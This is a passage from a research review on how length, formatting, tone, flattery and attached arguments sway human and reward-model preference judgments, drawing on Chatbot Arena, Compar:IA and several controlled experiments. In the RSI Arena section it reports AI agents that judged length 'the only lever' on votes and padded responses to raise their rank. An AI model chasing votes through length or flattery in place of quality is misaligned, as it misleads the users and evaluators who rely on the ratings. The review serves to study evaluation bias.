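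The method starts from the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. Each vote becomes one row of data, with a 1 in the column of the model on the left, a −1 in the column of the model on the right, and a 0 for every other model. A logistic regression finds the model scores that best predict which side won. Style control adds a column for each feature of style:

log-odds(A beats B) = r_A − r_B + γ_length × z_length + γ_bold × z_bold + …

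Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two models. Each z measures how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, and each γ is the change in log-odds that goes with one unit of that difference. The regression estimates the scores and the γ terms together.

LMSYS computed each z in two steps. It first divided the difference between the two answers by their total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

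A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 if the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 40 and 20. This fits the common-sense view that 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. LMSYS then rescaled the results so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all comparisons. Each γ therefore describes the effect of a gap of ordinary size, and the values for features as different as word counts and headings can be compared in the same table.

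LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length. If two models have equal scores and one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer's log-odds of winning are 0.249, so it wins 56% of the time. Some papers report this kind of coefficient as a percentage change in the odds, which here would be +28%, although the win rate rises only from 50% to 56%.

The adjustment also changes the ranking. Arenas usually put scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On that scale, a model whose answers are on average one standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses about 43 points, because the regression attributes that part of its success to length.

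### Chatbot Arena: length first, markdown a distant second

Besides length, LMSYS counted three kinds of markdown, the plain-text marks that chat interfaces turn into lists, headings and bold type. It fitted the regression with length and markdown together, then with each alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
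| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival on all three markdown features, but no longer, would win only about 52% of contests that would otherwise be even. Lists appear to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, because answers with many list items also tend to be long.

Several models changed rank substantially when LMSYS controlled for response length and formatting. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. This adjustment, called style control, has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025.

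In 2025 Arena added emoji and tone to the features its ranking adjusts for. A language model classified the tone of each chatbot's side of the conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. After the adjustment, expressive models such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

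The 64% win rate does not account for which models wrote the answers, so it would also rise if stronger models tended to be more cheerful. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54% of the time. Arena suspects this comes from users who ask the chatbot to "roast" them. In those cases the user requested the harsh tone, so it would be odd to call a preference for it a bias.

### Why estimates shrink when features go in together

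Zilinskas and colleagues measured more features than LMSYS, using 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA that had a winner. They counted only the text on the screen when the person voted, which mattered because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. They compared answers on formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety (the share of different words in a moving 50-word window).

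The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it is one standard deviation ahead on a feature, after accounting for which of 116 models wrote it.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
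| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These effects are modest. In an even contest, an effect of +19.0% raises the chance of winning to 54.3%, and one of +11.0% raises it to 52.6%. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes. In that set, the effect of bold was +20.4% before adjusting for length and language, so the smaller set of votes does not explain the fall to +11.0%.

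The estimates shrink because the features tend to appear in the same answers. Suppose bold and headings each add 0.10 to the log-odds per standard deviation, and their correlation is 0.6. An answer with one standard deviation more bold has, on average, 0.6 of a standard deviation more headings. An analyst who leaves out headings will estimate the effect of bold at about 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16. Including headings in the regression lowers that estimate to 0.10.

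Adding up the estimates in the first column would therefore count the same votes several times. Their sum implies that an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five formatting features would win 67% of even contests. The second column, which estimates the five together, implies 59%. This combined figure is also more reliable than the separate estimates in that column, because if bold and headings nearly always appear together, how the effect is divided between them depends on the few answers that have one without the other.

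The +8.3% for length is hard to interpret for the same reason. The Compar:IA regression also includes a cruder measure of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as an answer gets longer, because common words repeat. Its coefficient is −26.3%, so it probably absorbs much of the advantage of long answers. Length had the largest coefficient before the language measures were added, so the result may not contradict Chatbot Arena, where length dominated. The two arenas also scaled length differently. Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in tokens, so 500 extra tokens count the same whether the rival answer has 100 tokens or 2,000.

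Vocabulary variety measured in the moving window hardly depends on length. Its association with voters' choices stayed positive when the team excluded common function words, and also when it excluded capitalized words as a rough way of removing names. It is not clear exactly what voters are responding to. Varied wording could make an answer more pleasant to read, or it could indicate that the answer covers more specific points.

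Much of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. When the regression omits model scores, the estimates are +29.1% for bold and +32.3% for vocabulary variety, because some models both win more and write in a distinctive way. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, which uses a different set of votes, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without style control and first with it.

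### Slow answers and missing formatting

Waiting time is harder to study because most arenas do not report it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) does, for an arena built into the company's chat application. A registered user chats with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers to compare that model's next reply with another model's. The user can decline before seeing either reply. If they accept, both replies stream onto the screen together, so the user may see one finish before the other.

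Length mattered a great deal here too. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Those figures add up to 87%, and ties account for most of the rest. If being shown on the left or right makes no difference, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. These are raw win rates, so they include any advantage that wordy models had for other reasons.

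Scale AI then fitted a style-controlled ranking with terms for length, markdown and loading time. Users tended to choose the answer that took longer to load. The company suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, perhaps unconsciously.

That is plausible, but other explanations fit as well. A reasoning model spends longer on some questions than on others, and it may do especially well on those questions. The model's overall score would not capture this, so the improvement would appear in the regression as an effect of waiting time. Long answers also take more time to load. The regression includes length only as a linear effect of the token difference, so any nonlinear effect could end up in the loading-time term. Scale AI does not report the size of that term.

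Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh, while the version without extended thinking fell only from second to fourth. The adjustment removes an unearned advantage if users favor answers because they waited for them, but it unfairly lowers the model's rank if the extra thinking time made the answers better. Randomly delaying some answers by a few seconds would distinguish these explanations, since the delay could not improve the text. Copilot Arena avoided the problem by holding back the faster suggestion until both were ready.

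Loading time is part of how a response is displayed rather than its text, so it can influence a reward model only indirectly, through differences between the writing of slow and fast models.

In SEAL Showdown, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without markdown when Scale AI called them through the API. Scale AI showed the text as it arrived and did not ask the models for formatting. Both ranked low. Controlling for markdown raised o3 from ninth to fifth and increased o4-mini's score, though not its rank. This evidence is observational, since the two models tended to return plain text and were not randomly assigned to do so. It suggests that a default setting, which one line of instructions might have changed, can lower a model's rank by several places.

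### When developers train on the votes

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed votes into the next round of training. Ten AI agents each had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model, a language model not yet trained to act as an assistant, into an assistant. People at a conference and online then compared the ten results in a blind arena.

The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes in which the two answers differed in length and the voter picked a winner. Its win rate rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as its rival to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the short answers were probably just bad. The lowest-rated model had a median answer of 473 characters, and a fifth of its answers were under 150.

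Each agent then received the votes from between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own model, and three more days of training. Nobody told the agents that length mattered. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on the votes and changed its instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another chose its prompts and model versions partly by using a reward model. By the agent's own measurement, this reward model agreed with the votes about as well as length alone did.

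The model that had finished last gained the most, and its median response length rose from 61 tokens to 508. Without style adjustment, its gap behind NVIDIA's own assistant shrank from 386 points to 81. With the adjustment, the gap shrank from 207 points to 35, so more than half of the improvement remained, as one would expect if many of the old answers had been too short to be useful. On standard benchmarks, the model closed only another 4% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant.

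Models could also improve without writing longer answers. One gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The top model kept its rank even though its median answer length fell from 519 tokens to 305. Another model's answers got longer, and it did slightly worse.

A second arena tested the retrained models, so Huang and colleagues could estimate the style coefficients twice. They used the same features and nearly the same scaling as LMSYS.

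| Feature | First round | Second round | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Lists | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Headings | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bold | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Bold text appeared to matter in the first round but not in the second, while the estimated effect of length more than doubled. The combined effect of the four features hardly changed, and in both rounds an answer one standard deviation ahead on all four would win about two-thirds of otherwise even contests. With around a thousand votes per round, the study measured the appeal of long, formatted answers fairly well but could not identify which of these features people liked.

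### Are longer answers simply better?

The main objection to calling voters' preference for length and structure a bias is that both may be real merits. A longer answer can cover more of the question, and headings can make it easier to use. If they are merits, removing their influence from a ranking would also remove some of the quality that the votes were supposed to measure.

Some of the Compar:IA results are consistent with the view that people choose longer answers because they want complete ones. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were fairly short, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were already long. However, a simple preference for length could also weaken as answers get longer.

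Voters also seemed to care whether formatting suited the task. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding questions and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold helped with explanations and advice but showed no clear benefit in translations, which rarely need emphasis. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks using simple keyword rules they had not checked, so these differences are only suggestive.

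Other results are easier to explain as a response to appearance. In conversations with a single question, bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after all the controls. In longer conversations the figure was 3.1%, while the association between vocabulary variety and winning barely changed. Perhaps bold type sways people most when they have little else to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or habits.

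Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the arena ranking for formatting brings it closer to seven benchmarks of ability, as it should if voters' taste for formatting has nothing to do with ability. The adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703 across 38 models. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. None of these changes was clearly different from zero, so the adjustment may do no harm, but there is no sign that it measures capability better. The team recommends publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

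This result counts against the idea that style control uncovers a model's true skill. It is much weaker evidence that formatting improves answers. A company with the money to build a very capable model can also afford to train it heavily on human preferences, and that training may teach it to use more bold type. Formatting would then correlate with capability without making the answers better. The benchmarks also concentrate on subjects like mathematics, science and programming, so they provide little evidence about the quality of an email draft or a recipe. GPT-5.3, whose live rank changed dramatically, was missing from the Epoch comparison.

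Fradkin and colleagues controlled for accuracy more directly. They had a language model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10, then included the score in their regression, along with the identity of the model that wrote the answer. The 60% win rate for an answer one standard deviation longer comes from this regression. Bold text and headings added very little to the win rate, as on Chatbot Arena in 2024.

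Accuracy affected choices more than any feature of style, but mostly at the low end of the scale. With everything else equal, the average user picked an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but picked a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. By these estimates, tripling the length of the answer scored 7 would give it a slight edge over the perfect one, about 52% to 48%. Tripling the length of the answer scored 3 would still leave it losing to the one scored 7 about 65% of the time.

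So accuracy does not fully explain why people prefer long answers. They may still have good reasons, since one of two equally accurate answers can explain more. The accuracy scores are also imperfect. When the team grouped the scores into low, medium and high, a second language model gave the same rating as the first on about 81% of answers. If careful answers tend to be longer, a preference for accuracy that the scores don't capture would look like a preference for length. Some of the preference for length would instead look like a preference for accuracy if the scores are too high for long answers.

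Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how much users' tastes differ. Only about 9% prefer shorter answers, but 46% dislike emoji and 42% prefer answers without tables. On average, emoji and tables slightly raise an answer's chance of being chosen. A reward model trained on everyone's votes would learn that average preference, and the resulting chatbot would use more emoji even with the 46% of users who dislike them.

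Language models used to judge answers respond to length and formatting differently from people. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with human votes on a sample of 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions. People favored longer answers more than any of the six models did, while all six favored bold text more than people did. These differences were not statistically clear on technical questions, though that part of the sample was small. The comparison cannot show who was right about a given answer, but a developer who replaces human votes with one of these models would reduce the preference for length and increase the preference for bold text.

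### What the votes alone cannot settle

More votes of the same kind would not resolve the dispute. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for language-model judges, and the same algebra applies to people. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 62% of the time, a gap of 0.5 in log-odds. The long answer might be better by 0.5, with voters indifferent to length, or the answers might be equally good, with length itself worth 0.5. If each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length, both explanations predict the same results in every comparison, including those with other answers. Extra votes therefore measure the 0.5 more precisely but don't show how much of it is due to length. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, and every division between quality and length still fit the data equally well.

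Style control can still estimate an effect of length because it gives each model one score for all its answers. Each model's answers vary in length, and the regression tests whether the model wins more often with its longer ones. Reading the result as pure bias assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, which is the point in dispute. Without that assumption, Chatbot Arena's 0.249 for length combines the effect of length itself with any difference in quality that accompanies it, just as the lead of the second answers in HelpSteer2-Preference could combine position and quality. Measuring one kind of quality separately, as Fradkin and colleagues did with accuracy, removes that kind from the estimate but not the kinds left unmeasured.

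Arenas can separate the effects of style and content by showing people the same content in two styles. Any difference in votes must then come from the style, because the quality of the content is equal by design. Xu and colleagues confirmed that adding such pairs lets the regression separate the two effects for language-model judges. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that arenas vary formatting at random.

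Formatting is much easier to test this way than length, because it is hard to make an answer three times as long without adding or repeating something. But even a test showing that bold type wins votes would not show whether it helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people learn from teaching materials. If voters choose bold type because it helps them find the answer, they are not making a mistake. To find out whether it does help, researchers would need to test how well people understood each version as well as which one they chose.

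## Deliberately flawed answers: testing style against accuracy

When people vote for long, well-formatted answers in public arenas, it is unclear how much they like the style and how much the content. Experimenters who write the answers themselves can decide which ones are wrong, short or badly written, and see which flaw loses the most votes. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance* with 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress.

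GPT-4 wrote six versions of each answer, all about 100 words long. One was correct. Three contained factual errors: one minor error, about three minor ones, or about three major ones. The minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, and some of the major ones were absurd, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The other two versions were factually correct but imitated English learners, an advanced one who makes spelling mistakes and an intermediate one who makes serious grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 also wrote a 50-word answer of each kind, for twelve versions in all. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

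Pairing every version with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 American crowd workers judged them, choosing one answer or a tie. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also acted as judges. The answers and the model judges date from 2023, so the results for models are weak evidence about current ones.

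Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry curve on the same scale as the arena rankings, so a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. After each comparison, version A's rating changes by 32 × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is A's actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss) and E_A is the score predicted from the two ratings. If two versions have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Because the order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in different random orders.

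| Version | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words | GPT-4, 100 words | GPT-4, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 | 1482 | 1096 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 | 1415 | 988 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 | 1206 | 851 |
| Several major errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 | 861 | 710 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 | 1213 | 824 |
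| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 | 771 | 582 |

### What each flaw cost

Wu and Aji's central finding is that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Crowd workers did so even when the errors were major. They rated a 100-word answer with several major errors 55 points above a correct 50-word answer, which implies that the flawed answer would win about 58% of comparisons between the two, counting a tie as half a win. The flawed answer was also rated 10 points above the ungrammatical one, but that gap is too small to mean much, since the sampling error on a gap between two crowd ratings is roughly 17 points if the votes were independent.

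The experts disagreed with the crowd about major errors. They rated the answer with several major errors 137 points below the short correct one and 216 below the ungrammatical one. But they rated an answer with one minor error above a short correct one. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so these gaps have a sampling error of around 70 points. GPT-4 rated the answer with major errors below the short one but above the ungrammatical one.

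Careless clicking cannot fully explain the crowd's ratings, because random votes would shrink every gap by about the same proportion. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, halving the length lowered the rating by 93 points with the crowd and 154 with the experts. Major errors lowered it by about 50 and 234 points, respectively. The crowd's penalty for shortness was 60% of the experts', but its penalty for major errors was only 21%. Raters can see length at a glance, but to find an error they have to read the answer and know something about the subject.

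Comparing errors with length does not fully separate substance from style, because a 50-word answer usually contains less information than a longer one. Even so, choosing a longer answer with several major errors over a short correct one is hard to defend.

### Judging accuracy on its own

Perhaps the workers noticed the errors but cared more about detail. To test this, Wu and Aji asked judges to compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language.

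Judging accuracy separately helped GPT-4 a great deal. In its overall verdicts, it had rated answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, but on accuracy alone it rated them 165 points below. Ungrammatical but factually correct answers went from 90 points below those with major errors to 224 points above.

Crowd workers did not improve in the same way. When they compared 50-word answers on accuracy, they rated the correct ones 963 and those with several major errors 955, almost the same. Experts rated the same two versions about 250 points apart. The conference version of the study (Wu and Aji, 2025) reports no significant improvement in crowd evaluations. The crowd workers' main problem was therefore probably that they failed to detect errors, and changing the question does not solve that.

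Length even affected judgments of accuracy. Among answers without errors, the crowd rated the 100-word ones 93 points higher for accuracy than the 50-word ones. People may assume that a more detailed answer comes from a better-informed source.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) similarly found that a flaw in one quality affected ratings of another. They sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Once an answer seems bad, people may expect to find other faults in it. Ratings of different qualities are therefore not independent measurements unless annotators can assess each quality.

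People can miss errors even when they are looking for them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), an annotator planted false information in 88 highly rated Korean answers. Three reviewers then checked whether each altered passage was true and missed the error in 34 cases (39%). Some planted errors may have been unclear, but ordinary annotators have a harder task because nobody points them to the suspect passage.

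### Confident and cautious wording

If annotators cannot check an answer's facts, they may rely on how confident it sounds. Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding a hidden instruction to the prompts of five models to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

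The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowd workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Because the instructions might change the number of real errors, the researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

Workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also penalized cautious wording for errors that weren't there, reporting more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

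Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These figures don't show how much assertiveness itself raises a rating, since better answers may justify a more assertive tone. The study collected ratings rather than choices, so it doesn't give the percentage of people who preferred the assertive version.

Annotators seem to penalise caution more than they reward extra confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers received slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary ones, while cautious answers received the lowest. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also found, in existing preference data, that annotators tended to reject answers with hedges such as "I'm not sure" but did not favour emphatic expressions of certainty. Plain answers won 9% more often than emphatic ones. A model trained on these choices could learn to drop its hedges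 without learning to add words like "definitely".

### Editing one feature at a time

Wu and Aji's answers differed in more than their intended flaws, because GPT-4 wrote each version separately. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change only one feature of an existing answer. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Annotators compared the two rewrites.

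The team tested five features, with 100 pairs for each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. They could choose a tie and had to explain their choice. For four of the features, the annotators were paid workers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had passed a screening test. Three of the researchers judged the fifth, vagueness, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew the hypothesis, so that result deserves less weight.

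The same pairs went to four reward models, all trained on a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs.

| Feature added | People chose the version with it | Reward models chose the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | About the same as the models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Less often than the models | About 61% |

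People and reward models both strongly preferred structured answers. People resisted padding, jargon and vagueness far more than the reward models did. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

The human percentages come from majority votes, which exaggerate the preferences of individual annotators. They also exclude ties and split votes, leaving 89 pairs for length and 91 for jargon, with sampling errors of four or five points. The reported agreement between annotators suggests that roughly 43% of individual votes went to the longer version and 34% to the one with jargon. A developer who trains on individual votes would therefore see a weaker dislike of both length and jargon.

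The result for structure agrees with the arena correlations, where lists and headings usually go with more votes. Longer answers also win in arenas, but here people usually rejected the longer version. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so it was likely to add padding, whereas arena answers are often longer because they cover more. Wu and Aji's short answers, which had room for less information, also did badly. These results suggest that people mostly want the extra content and tolerate the length that comes with it.

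People's comments fit this explanation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was among the features that carried the most weight in people's ratings. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, while 7% asked for a shorter one. These are associations from ordinary conversations, and the 24% figure combines requests for length with requests for detail.

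### Why reward models like what people reject

A reward model learns from whole answers, in which many features occur together. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, the chosen answers contained jargon more often than the rejected ones. Technical terms may be common in answers from models that are accurate on the subject. A reward model can then learn to score jargon highly, even though people dislike it when it adds nothing.

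The reward models also exaggerated weak patterns. On the edited pairs, length had a correlation of −0.09 with people's choices and 0.67 with the reward models' choices. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models also respond to the writing styles of particular language models. Similarity to one model's style explained, on average, about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked answers, but 4% to 16% for certain models.

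Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the gap by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Training on the combined pairs for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the models' preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. The same method slightly reduced agreement with people on structure and flattery. The result for structure is unsurprising, since the added examples taught the models to reject a feature that people liked.

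### How much flattery do people like?

The even split on flattery may reflect how little of it the answers contained. GPT-4o had instructions to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without overdoing it. Other experiments suggest that the amount and kind of flattery matter.

In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had 1,003 participants read responses to personal and workplace conflicts, written at five levels of validation from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation at first, then fell. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people associated an excited tone, but not an obsequious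 one, with good qualities.

The measured effect of flattery also depends on what it is compared with. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned about 200 people in each of two studies to one of four versions of the same assistant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the ordinary assistant and two versions told to be more agreeable, but it was lower for a version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test where users argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version kept 81.9% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant already agreed with users often, so making it more agreeable may have added little that people liked.

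### Can an edit to style leave content untouched?

Most of these experiments used a language model to change the style, which often changed the content too. When Hosking and colleagues asked for cautious answers, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. They excluded refusals from the main analysis, but other changes were less obvious. One model, told to answer cautiously a question about making sloe gin, wrote that it knew little about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead, so a reader who marks that answer down is responding to its content as well as its tone.

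Rewriting twice removes some of these side effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE*, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used it. For example, language models tend to fix typos whenever they rewrite something, so comparing an original with its rewrite would mix the effect of the intended change with that of better spelling. Comparing two rewrites cancels out the effect of spelling, because both have been corrected.

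The method works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the score in either version. Typo fixes may meet these conditions, but changes in length often won't. Lengthening an answer tends to add claims and shortening it tends to remove them, so the difference in claims remains. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' own example, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer one also mentions 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and the stress hormone cortisol, in much stiffer language. People who reject it may dislike the wording more than the length.

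The compared answers also differ in other ways. In another of the paper's examples, the vague answer is a bulleted list and the specific answer is prose, so a reward model that scores the vague one higher may do so because of the bullets. The jargon experiment compared technical language with text that GPT-4o had simplified for non-experts. People's 20.9% support for jargon might have been higher against an ordinary answer.

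Even a simple paraphrase can change what an answer claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across their rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to increase certainty than to reduce it. In one medical example, a possible explanation for a feature on a chest scan became a definite one.

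When the evidence is uncertain, a hedge is part of the claim. Readers who prefer "this drug causes headaches" to "this drug may cause headaches" are choosing a stronger claim as well as a more confident tone. None of these experiments isolated formatting by changing only bold type or list markers. Even Bharadwaj and colleagues' result for structure, the clearest human preference among their five features, relies on text that a language model rewrote.

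## Arguments attached to answers: the plausibility-rating experiment

Showing an argument beside an answer can influence annotators even if the answer itself doesn't change. Annotators sometimes write such arguments themselves, but a language model can produce one for any answer, right or wrong. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these arguments shift people's judgments on everyday questions that need no expert knowledge.

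The experiment used 50 questions about social situations and 50 about general knowledge, drawn from two multiple-choice datasets. Each question was paired with the answer its dataset marks as correct and with one incorrect answer picked at random, giving 200 question-answer pairs. OpenAI's model GPT-4o then wrote one argument for each answer and one against it, each at most two sentences long. It was told to defend the assigned side "no matter what". In a small preliminary test of four models, four annotators had found GPT-4o's arguments the most convincing.

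Raters scored one answer at a time as 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) or 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both, which produced 3,000 new ratings. For answers shown without an argument, the team reused 1,000 ratings from an earlier study.

The arguments contain only circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, not new evidence. One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is "bedroom". The argument for it is that a bedroom is quiet and private, and the argument against it is that people in many households share one.

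| Argument shown | Social, correct | Social, incorrect | General, correct | General, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Each figure averages 250 ratings. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the gap between two of these averages has a sampling error of about 0.1.

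Arguments against an answer had the largest effect, lowering ratings of correct answers by more than a point and of incorrect ones by about half a point. In one social question, Riley covers their arms with a blanket to keep warm, and raters judged how plausible it was that Riley first needed to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that Riley already seems to have the blanket. With that argument attached, the average rating fell by 3.2 points on a scale that spans four points.

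### Why an argument in favour can lower a rating

Arguments in favour of an answer raised the plausibility ratings of incorrect answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of correct answers, by 0.26 on social questions and 0.44 on general knowledge questions. For example, one question asks where a teacher is playing an upright piano and explaining a song to students. The rating for the correct answer, "music room", fell by a full point after raters read that schools typically keep pianos there.

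Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say only as much as they need to. If someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may conclude that it is no more than plausible. The rating scale could have strengthened this effect. Its middle label was "plausible", and GPT-4o, which had been asked to argue that answers were plausible, often used the word. A rater about to give "music room" a 5 might have taken the argument as a hint to give it a 3. Arguments that an answer is "very likely" might not backfire in this way, but the experiment did not include any.

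The drop also depends on comparing new ratings with those from the earlier study, whose raters may have been more generous to obvious answers. Comparisons among the new ratings avoid this problem, and in these, correct answers to social questions scored 1.1 points higher with an argument for them than with one against them. The direction of an argument therefore clearly matters, though the effect of showing an argument rather than none is less certain.

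The study also reports an "anchoring effect", in which answers with higher original ratings gained less from the arguments. Some of this is probably chance. If an average of only five ratings is high by luck, the average from five other people will tend to be lower. The length of an argument hardly affected how much the rating changed, but the two-sentence limit meant that length could not vary much.

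### How the correct answer loses its lead

On the social questions, the correct answer is rated about 1.8 points higher than the incorrect one when neither has an argument (4.11 against 2.34). If an interface shows an argument against the correct answer and one for the incorrect answer, the ratings become 2.72 and 2.81, so the correct answer no longer leads. On the general-knowledge questions, the lead falls from about 1.9 points to 0.4.

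| Arguments shown | Correct answer's lead, social | Correct answer's lead, general |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| Against the incorrect answer only | 2.26 | 2.39 |
| For the correct answer and against the incorrect one | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| For and against both answers | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| Against the correct answer and for the incorrect one | −0.09 | 0.42 |

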